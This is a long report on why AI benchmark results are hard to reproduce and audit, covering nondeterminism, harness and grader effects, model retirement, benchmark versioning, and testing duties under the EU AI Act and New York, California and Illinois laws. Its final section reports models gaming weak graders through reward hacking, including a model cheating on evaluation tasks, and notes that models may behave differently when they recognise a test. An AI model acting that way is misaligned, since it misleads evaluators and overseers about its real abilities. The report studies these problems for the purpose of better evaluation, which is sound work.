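A tiny numerical difference can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model produced "have" and the rest of the answer differed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and that it can also change the text at temperatures above zero. Fixing the random seed therefore isn't enough to reproduce a run. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in sampling, but it doesn't control the arithmetic behind the probabilities, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

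Changing the hardware or batch size can have a large effect on scores when a suite is small. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 points, or nearly three problems, compared with about one point on a set of 500 problems. When they stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, the variation disappeared on AIME'24 and almost disappeared on the larger set.

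Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order didn't depend on the batch size, and then got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Companies could offer this to testers, but outsiders who reach a model through a company's server can't make this change themselves. Identical outputs wouldn't make a score more accurate, because the answer the model always gives may be a lucky or unlucky one.

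### How close is close enough

Agents are especially sensitive to randomness, because an early difference changes what they do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times with each set-up. For each set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

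We should ask whether two results agree within an interval chosen beforehand. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across single runs. If two teams each run it once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so the scores should be within about 4.2 points of each other 95% of the time. If each team averages ten runs, that margin falls to about 1.3 points.

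A replication needs a wider margin because the teams' items may differ in difficulty. The margin would be about 6 points if each team ran its own set of 500 items once. If the same kind of noise applied to a suite of 71 tasks, like the capture-the-flag suite mentioned earlier, even a single rerun could differ from the first run by 11 points.

Two single runs can easily agree within a wide margin, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A real difference of three points would often go unnoticed. More runs reduce the effect of chance variation, but they don't remove a lasting difference between two set-ups.

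### What has to stay the same

To repeat a test, testers first need the same *model snapshot*, the exact saved state of the model. Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview got different results on "Cooling Tower" even though they had the same product name, so testers should report the checkpoint or dated version as well as the name.

Sampling settings can greatly affect one model's score and barely affect another's. In the simpler of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored about 64% at both its recommended setting and zero. A tester who chose temperature zero for repeatability would have lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by about a third without making the results any more repeatable.

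The number of attempts and the rule for combining them also have to stay the same. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

METR found small differences between its two harnesses, but the same study of coding agents found a large one. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the simple harness and 34.9% in the other, while DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and 34.4%. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points in the simple harness and by half a point in the other.

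*Packages and live services* can change even if nobody edits the suite. An item may download a software package or a web page, or send requests to a public service. When one of these changes, the item can become impossible for every model tested afterwards. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reviewed it extensively before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, including 12 with this problem.

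Testers can save copies of what the items depend on, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. They can also run each item's reference solution before each round of testing, since an item is broken if its known correct answer fails. That check won't catch a change that makes an item easier, such as someone publishing the solution online.

Memory limits affected scores when Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six levels of computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Increases up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't clearly change the score. Beyond that, the model solved tasks it couldn't solve before, for instance by installing large software libraries. Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the system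 stops the task. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.5 points.

*Time limits* make slow attempts fail. More than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues examined had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the suite's own harness, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. A busy server can therefore lower a score when the limit is tight. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, although it hasn't measured the effect formally. The slower calculations that make outputs identical could lower scores in the same way. A token limit doesn't depend on server speed, but it penalizes models that write a lot.

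Graders can reject correct work. In the repaired suite, Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Buchanan and colleagues attribute about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks to these five.

If an AI model grades the test, replacing that judge can change the score even when the written rubric stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 transcripts. One judge catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts, so the measured rate is 6.4%. A new judge catches 96% and wrongly flags 4%, so the measured rate is 8.6%. The rate has risen by a third, though the model's behavior hasn't changed. When misbehavior is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can matter more than a large change in the share of real cases caught, because the false-alarm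 rate applies to far more transcripts.

In the Terminal-Bench audit, Buchanan and colleagues gave three inexpensive models the same rubric and asked which of the 89 tasks were faulty. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini disagreed on 20 tasks, while GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed on only 10. The models were judging tasks rather than other models' behavior, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer or larger judge from the same company will give the same verdicts as the old one.

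### When the model is no longer available

AI companies withdraw old models, often within a year or two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired in February 2026, a year after its snapshot date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It plans to shut down o3 and the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027.

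For its January 2026 release, METR compared its old and new harnesses by running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks in both. A year later, repeating that comparison may require special access to models that have been shut down. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. METR had already run an early GPT-4 model and o1-preview on the new tasks in its old harness before OpenAI withdrew them. Those results are still useful, but nobody can now easily check how the two models would have done in the new harness.

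If a suite uses GPT-4o to grade answers, its maintainers will eventually have to replace the judge because OpenAI will retire the model, even if they want to change nothing else. While the old judge is still available, they should grade the same stored transcripts with both judges to measure how much the grades differ.

A model can also change while it is still available. Some product names refer to whichever version the company currently serves, so the same test may run on a different model next month. A dated snapshot avoids this, but the company can still change the software that runs the model. Testers can watch for such changes by regularly rerunning a few items and checking whether the results stay within the expected interval.

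Keeping a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can make a later rerun possible. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't run them without its cooperation. Anthropic retires models because the cost of offering them grows roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3 remained available after its retirement, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for future models.

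Tests are easier to repeat on models whose weights anyone can download. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview on their own machines, so another team can repeat the test years later if it has the weights, the harness and the same software for running the model. They used Devstral-2 through its developer's server, so an exact rerun depends partly on what that company keeps running.

When neither the service nor the weights are available, testers have only the old model's stored attempts. They can grade these again, check them for cheating or leave out faulty items, but they can't find out how the model would do on a new item.

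### Which changes break the series

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has numbered its releases according to what users can do with old results. A change to the first number means they have to rerun the models. A change to the second means they can regrade stored attempts, and a change to the third means they can reuse the old scores. This is more helpful than the International Network's scheme, which classifies changes by type, because a small bug fix can have a large effect on scores.

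Terminal-Bench calls for a full rerun when tasks are removed. This is stricter than necessary, because testers who have kept the results for each task can recalculate the old scores without the removed ones. It also allows users to reuse scores after the maintainers freeze a package that used to change. This may be too relaxed, because reuse is safe only if the frozen version behaves like the one in the earlier runs.

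For changes that affect the model's behavior, testers could do a *bridging run*, in which they run several models on both the old and the new version to measure how much the change moves their scores. With bridging runs and the adjustments above, the rule could look like this.

| Change | What testers should do | Can the series continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, or freezing a package at the version already in use | Reuse the old scores | Yes |
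| Removing items or counting fewer attempts | Recalculate from stored results | Yes, with the old scores recalculated |
| New grader code or a new judge | Regrade all stored attempts | Yes, if the records are complete |
| New snapshot of a judge whose old transcripts are lost | Bridging run | Only if the shift is small or consistent |
| New harness, tools, sampling settings, limits or serving software | Bridging run | Only if the shift is small or consistent |
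| New or reworded items | Bridging run, or linking through unchanged items | Only if the link is precise enough |
| A different skill or behavior, or no way to connect the versions | Start again | No |

The table omits changes of model snapshot because a new snapshot adds a model to the series without changing the test.

Whether a fault requires new runs can depend on how the maintainers repair it. The grader for one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task required agents to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. If the maintainers had dropped the requirement, they could have regraded the old attempts. They added it to the instructions instead, so the models need to attempt the task again.

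The repair of Terminal-Bench also shows why a bridging run needs several models of different strengths. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, and no combination moved by more than three places, but individual scores shifted by up to 12 points. On average, a score of 60% on the old version corresponded to about 64.5% on the new one. However, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness scored over 7 points higher than this relationship predicts, and the two weakest combinations did worse on the new version than on the old.

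A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best model, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a 12-point shift could move the same model across it. The uneven shifts can also distort a trend. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak models rarely solve even when the tasks work properly, so repairing them helps strong models more. If testers plotted old models' scores from version 2.0 and new models' scores from version 2.1 on the same line, progress would look faster than it was.

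## Audit trails and what the law asks of test records

An *audit trail* is the set of records that lets outsiders who can't rerun a test still check much of it. A versioned suite makes the trail easier to build, because testers can settle most of its contents before the test begins. The new American state laws on advanced AI call mainly for summaries of test results, and much less for the records behind them.

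### What an auditor needs

Suppose a company says its new model solved 42% of version 2.1 of a hacking suite, and its policy requires stronger safeguards only at 50%. To check this, an auditor first needs the items, graders and harness exactly as they were on the day of the test. A version number helps only if it always refers to the same files. The company can prove the files haven't changed with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. If the company publishes the hash before the test, the auditor can compute it again later and confirm that nobody has edited the suite since. The hash doesn't reveal the items, so this also works for secret suites. But a company could publish hashes of several suites and later produce whichever one gave the best result, so it also has to say in advance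 which hash counts.

The auditor also needs a log of every run, including runs that crashed and runs the company chose not to use. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single run has about a 50% chance of scoring below it. If the company runs the suite five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below the threshold rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Every run is genuine, so the auditor needs a complete count to detect that the company reported only the lowest score. The count should come from records the testing team can't easily edit, such as the company's records of computing use.

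Nobody can read every transcript, but a random sample can reveal grading errors. If graders marked 5% of a large set wrongly, an auditor who checks 59 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they marked 1% wrongly, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a company could offer transcripts it knows to be clean. A random sample can miss mistakes on the few long tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon, so it makes sense to check all of those.

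The auditor also needs the rule for interpreting the score, dated before the result. The rule should state how many attempts count, how to treat crashes and cheating, and what the company will do if the model reaches the threshold. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, show how much freedom testers have without such a rule. A company that could choose the rule afterwards might publish only the 11-hour estimate, and every attempt in its log would support that figure.

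Testers can keep records of adaptive search that are as complete as those of a fixed suite. If a red team says it got a model to write malware, the conversation log can prove it. A search that found nothing is harder to audit, because the log shows what the testers tried, but there is no list of what they should have tried. With a fixed suite, an auditor can compare the log with the list of items and see which are missing.

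### The score, the test and the model

These records are enough to verify a score, but not to show that the company ran the right test. For example, an auditor could confirm every detail of GPT-5.5's score under the token limit on AISI's narrow cyber suite without learning that the model does better when the limit is removed. To judge the choice of test, the auditor needs to know what danger the company was trying to rule out, what kind of attacker it had in mind and which other tests it considered. That judgment also requires knowledge of hacking or biology, and two competent auditors may disagree.

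It is also hard to verify that the tested model is the one on sale. A company may test a model before finishing its training, and a later checkpoint can be more dangerous, as with Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor inside the company could compare hashes of the tested weights and the weights on its servers. But customers use the weights together with filters, hidden instructions and other software, any of which can make the product more or less dangerous. AISI's attack rate for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, describes the model without OpenAI's filters.

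An auditor without access to the weights can only run some of the items on the released product and see whether the scores agree. This would catch a large change but not a small one. On a suite of 71 tasks, where two runs can differ by about 11 points by chance, a model that had become 8 points better at hacking since the company's test would usually pass the check.

### Standard tests and adversarial tests in European law

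Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers fixed and adversarial testing in a single clause. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of that evaluation. The European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models.

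The clause doesn't name a suite or require the items to stay the same. A protocol can also be a procedure, so a red-teaming exercise with a fixed budget and a fixed stopping rule might count as standardised. But the wording seems to rule out relying only on benchmark scores, because the duty includes adversarial testing, or only on improvised attacks, because the evaluation has to follow a standard protocol.

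Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* links the Code's testing duties to Article 55(1) of the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

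The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines model evaluations broadly as "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks". Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They can therefore choose fixed suites or other methods, and change their tests as methods improve.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories have to use methods that "minimize under-elicitation" and that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. They might adjust the computing budget, tools or prompts, or fine-tune the model. The institute's review of developers' disclosures found examples such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. A company that does this well will learn more about what its model can do, but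 its score will be less comparable with that of a rival that made different adjustments. Under the Code, evaluations should also be reproducible, which requires a record of the adjustments as well as the test items.

Benchmarks have a more direct legal effect in the Code's rules on outside testing. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says signatories must have independent evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence that a model is similarly safe.

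A small suite is poor evidence for such a claim, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With the standard error of 3.1 points in the earlier example of 200 shared items, two models with identical scores could differ in true ability by about 6 points in either direction. A company claiming the exemption should have to show that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. For a margin of 3 points, the company would need about 850 shared items, assuming the scores were identical.

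### New York's replication duty

New York nearly required AI developers to keep an audit trail detailed enough for others to replicate their tests. The requirement was in the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. On March 27, 2026, she signed a new version that closely follows California's law.

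The New York State Senate's new text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and drops the replication duty. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model (one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train), it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Another team couldn't repeat a test from these summaries.

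The act requires developers to keep only the information they redact from documents they publish, and to keep it for five years. A company could still delete transcripts that it never put in such a document. The state office in charge of the act may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could restore part of the lost duty by regulation.

The act could also make a fixed suite binding on a company that chooses to use one. Each large developer must publish and comply with a framework that covers "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. If the framework names a suite and a threshold, ignoring them could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives the company a reason to make vaguer promises and not name a suite.

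A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to change a test quietly, but a company could apparently still see a score, raise its threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. To check that the threshold was set before the score was known, an auditor would need the date of the change as well as the final framework.

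Each company also decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, so the law leaves it partly to the developer to determine whether the tested model is the released one. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers also have almost complete discretion over outside assessment. That is a fair reading of the law, which requires developers to describe how they use third parties but sets no minimum for that use.

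### California's auditors and Illinois's audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also relies on published frameworks. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature's digest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

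In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither specifies which tests developers must run. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to become "independent verification organizations". The state has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules. Applicants will have to list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, and the state will consider "failure to maintain adequate documentation" as one of the grounds for suspending them. They will also have to submit summaries of their methods every year. If the state publishes enough detail, outsiders could see which test suites auditors consider useful and when auditors replace those suites.

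The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the act says that no developer has to hire one of these organizations. It does offer a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit of the model under a recognized standard is relevant to the case, although not conclusive.

Starting on January 1, 2029, the other law requires auditors to register with the state before they carry out certain audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that a registered auditor must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company while working on the audit. These rules help readers decide whether to trust an auditor, but they don't prevent an honest auditor from using a bad test.

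Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The developer must also publish its risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

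Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. But an audit can show that a process works as intended without showing that it is adequate. An Illinois auditor has to decide whether the company complied with the act, including whether it followed its own framework. If the company commits to an easy test in its framework, the auditor can confirm that it ran the test and reported the result correctly. The act calls for auditors who find material deviations to recommend ways to improve compliance, but it does not call for them to recommend better tests.

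The retention rule requires the company to keep the audit report, but the report may describe transcripts without containing them. A later investigator could then read the auditor's conclusions but not regrade the attempts. This matters most once the company has withdrawn the model.

### Guidance for benchmark tests

Official guidance on benchmarks is more technical, but voluntary. NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST said that consistent practices to support validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on how reliably AI agents behave, which matters whenever a score depends on repeated attempts.

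A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST tested generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models can separate differences in ability from differences in the difficulty of questions, and in many cases they gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods. The test record should therefore include results for each item and attempt, because an auditor can't repeat the calculation from a single average.

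The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves red-teaming and the interpretation of results out of its guide to automated tests. The guide's practices apply to many tests of agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for questions such as how to design the harness or configure the isolated computer in which the agent works. An auditor could follow the guide closely and still have no official rule for deciding whether a red team had searched hard enough.

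The table shows which kind of testing each text requires.

| Text | Does it require a fixed suite? | Does it require adaptive testing? | What it asks of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No named suite, but standardised protocols | Yes, adversarial testing | Documentation of adversarial testing |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | No, though benchmark results can support an exemption | Not one set method, but strong elicitation suited to likely misusers | Reproducible evaluations |
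| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Published summaries; redacted material kept for five years |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Summaries of risk assessments |
| California's SB 813 (voluntary for developers) | No, but auditors list their benchmarks | No | Summaries of auditors' methods |
| California's AB 1405 | No | No | Signed and dated audit reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | Machine-readable summaries and annual audit reports |
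| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | No, but it gives advice on running benchmarks | No | Advice on transparency and reproducibility |

Only Article 55 clearly requires adversarial testing, and no text requires every company to run the same test items. An adversarial test could follow a fixed script, so Article 55 doesn't necessarily require testers to adapt to the model's answers.

### Why a regulator might want a common test

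One legal argument for a common suite is equal treatment. Suppose two companies both promise stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, but one uses an easier suite. A model that would score 60% on the easy suite and 30% on the hard one would need the safeguards only at the company with the easier suite. New York's act would allow this because it lets each company define its own thresholds. With a common suite and threshold, equally capable models would at least face the same requirement, if the testers also used comparable harnesses and budgets.

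A company should also be able to *contest a decision*. If a regulator restricts a model because of its score on a fixed suite, the company can point to a faulty item or grader and ask for the score to be recalculated. Companies need this option, since the audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found faults in 28 of 89 tasks. Members of the public who think the regulator was too lenient can make the same kind of challenge if they have access to the records.

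Adaptive tests are harder to contest when they find nothing. If a regulator restricts a model because a red team broke it, the company can replay the attack and dispute whether the output was dangerous. But suppose a regulator approves a model because experts searched for two weeks and found no failures. A critic can say the experts should have tried something else, but without access to the same model, can't prove that it would have worked.

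A fixed suite also gives thresholds a more stable meaning, as long as developers haven't trained on its items. Companies can prepare for a limit of 50% on version 2.1 of a suite, and voters can see if the government later raises it. A limit based on whether an expert can get dangerous help from the model changes depending on which expert does the testing.

A fixed threshold still needs a rule for measurement error, and neither the New York nor the Illinois act provides one. Suppose a regulator uses 71 tasks to represent a much larger set of possible hacking tasks. A model that would solve 55% of the larger set has about a 20% chance of scoring below 50% on the 71. The regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the true figure is below 50%. The model would then have to score about 40% or less on the 71 tasks, or about 47% or less on a suite of 1,000. This rule would give companies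 a reason to run larger tests and make a dangerous model less likely to pass a short one.

Equal treatment could also mean an equal procedure, with the same budget, access and number of testers for every company. Learner drivers take their tests on different roads in different traffic, and most people accept this because examiners apply the same criteria. But driving examiners test thousands of candidates, so officials can compare examiners' pass rates and notice one who is too lenient. There are far fewer frontier models, and each differs from the last, so it would take much longer to discover that one red team was more lenient than another.

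### Box-ticking and tests that go out of date

Critics of mandatory tests worry that companies will run the required suite, file the result and stop looking for other dangers. Companies may also train their models to pass the suite. This objection is serious when a law treats a good score as proof of safety, but weaker when the law uses the suite as a minimum and also requires adversarial testing, as Article 55 does. Even then, a company could hire a weak red team, so the adversarial testing is useful only if someone checks its quality.

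Audits can become a formality too. According to the blog AnIntent, NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, objected to the Illinois act because no recognized standards exist for auditing frontier AI. If that is correct, "generally accepted auditing standards" will cover how to sample records and stay independent, but not how to recognize a good test of hacking ability. This is a reason to write better standards, but the audits can still be useful, because an auditor needs no special theory of AI to notice that a company deleted four of its five runs or backdated its threshold.

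Legislators may also write a particular test into law and be unable to change it quickly enough. The best models came close to solving AISI's narrow cyber suite in 2026. If a statute had tied a danger threshold to that suite, nearly every new leading model would have crossed it, and regulators could no longer have used the test to tell which of them needed the strongest safeguards.

The existing laws avoid this by referring to outside standards. The EU uses the phrase "state of the art", New York tells developers to address national and international standards in their frameworks, and California's SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria regularly. These provisions can stay current without a new vote, but a company can't test its model against "the state of the art" in advance and know that it will pass.

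A regulator could keep more stability by naming a version of the test suite and an expiry date. Before that date, and before models saturated the old version, it could require companies to run both the old version and its replacement, and use the results to set the new threshold at about the same level of ability. The statute would need to set out only the procedure for replacing versions, and experts could choose the test items.

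### Secret items and confidential audits

Some test records are dangerous to publish. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more contagious would help someone who wanted to do it. Publishing test items also risks contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program that addresses contamination by testing models on blind data, which they haven't seen before. The program will begin with models that process both images and text.

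Confidential test records can still be audited. In Illinois, a company can show an auditor its unredacted materials and impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises or forbidding copies and notes. These rules are sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but applying them to every record could make the audit much less useful, because an auditor who can't copy transcripts or take notes will struggle to regrade even a small sample.

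One solution would be to let the auditor choose the sample, run an independent grader on a company computer with no internet connection, and leave with only the scores, the hashes and a list of discrepancies. The Illinois act doesn't require companies to allow this, but an auditor has grounds to ask for it because the act provides for access to everything "reasonably necessary".

Most of an audit trail is safe to publish. A company can disclose the number of items and runs, the limits on computing, the margin of error, the threshold and the date it adopted the threshold without telling anyone how to make a weapon. It may have commercial reasons to withhold some of these details, but it should have to defend those reasons separately from the claim of public danger.

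The public still has to trust the auditor about the rest. Because of Anthropic's redactions, for example, readers of METR's assessment can examine its reasoning but can't check whether the hidden evidence supports it. The Illinois act makes this trust easier to justify by banning payments that depend on the result and financial interests between auditor and developer. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a more lenient one the following year, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. The state could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors.

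## How developers' optimization weakens a fixed suite

A score can overstate what a model can do even when an auditor confirms that the company ran the test and reported the result accurately. A fixed suite gives developers an unchanging target, and scores can rise in six ways without a matching rise in ability. Test items can leak into the training data. A developer can train on similar tasks, release whichever variant of a model scores best, or publish only its good results. The model can exploit a faulty grader, or behave differently because it recognizes the test. Most of this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Each problem shows up differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

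### Memorized questions

Language models learn from text collected from the internet, which includes published test questions and their answers. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. This contamination shows up as better scores on old items than on new ones of the same difficulty.

The best-known measurement is in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which studied GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems on which top models scored over 95%. For the study, people wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

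The researchers compared the two sets to check that the new problems weren't harder. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

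The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was only moderate (r² = 0.36). Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, solved more than half of the new problems despite a 6% drop.

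The leading models may have escaped because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models were good enough not to need the memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorization, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone. But this explanation is reassuring only about items that are easy for a model. Memorized answers can still determine whether it gets items at the edge of its ability right, and testers need those items to tell whether it has crossed a danger threshold.

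### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that OpenAI began after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

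OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Other tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole suite, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%.

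Contamination raises scores on such tests, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the unmentioned detail. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that the model remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

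OpenAI then used adaptive search to look for memorized answers. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw details out of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could change its approach after each reply. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model recalled details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, OpenAI had a second model check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the models it was questioning. OpenAI published examples instead of a count for each model, so the audit shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added to the models' scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

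OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each task, found 249.

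A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some of those passes may have been legitimate, because an overly strict test still accepts a correct solution that happens to use the expected names. But other tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

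Weak tests also let a model game its grader. If training rewards anything that passes, and the training tasks have weak tests too, the model can learn to satisfy tests instead of solving problems. The sign of this is a passing solution that a person reading it would reject, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks. Overly strict tests lower scores and weak ones raise them, so the two faults can partly cancel in the average while many individual results remain wrong.

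### Training on similar tasks

A developer can keep every test item out of its training data and still train for the test by collecting or generating thousands of similar tasks. This shows when scores on the suite rise much more than scores on other tests of the same ability. New items written to the same plan may not reveal the problem, because the model has practiced that kind of item.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They fine-tuned a model several times on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely related to the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, so the model had mostly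 learned which answers do well in that setting.

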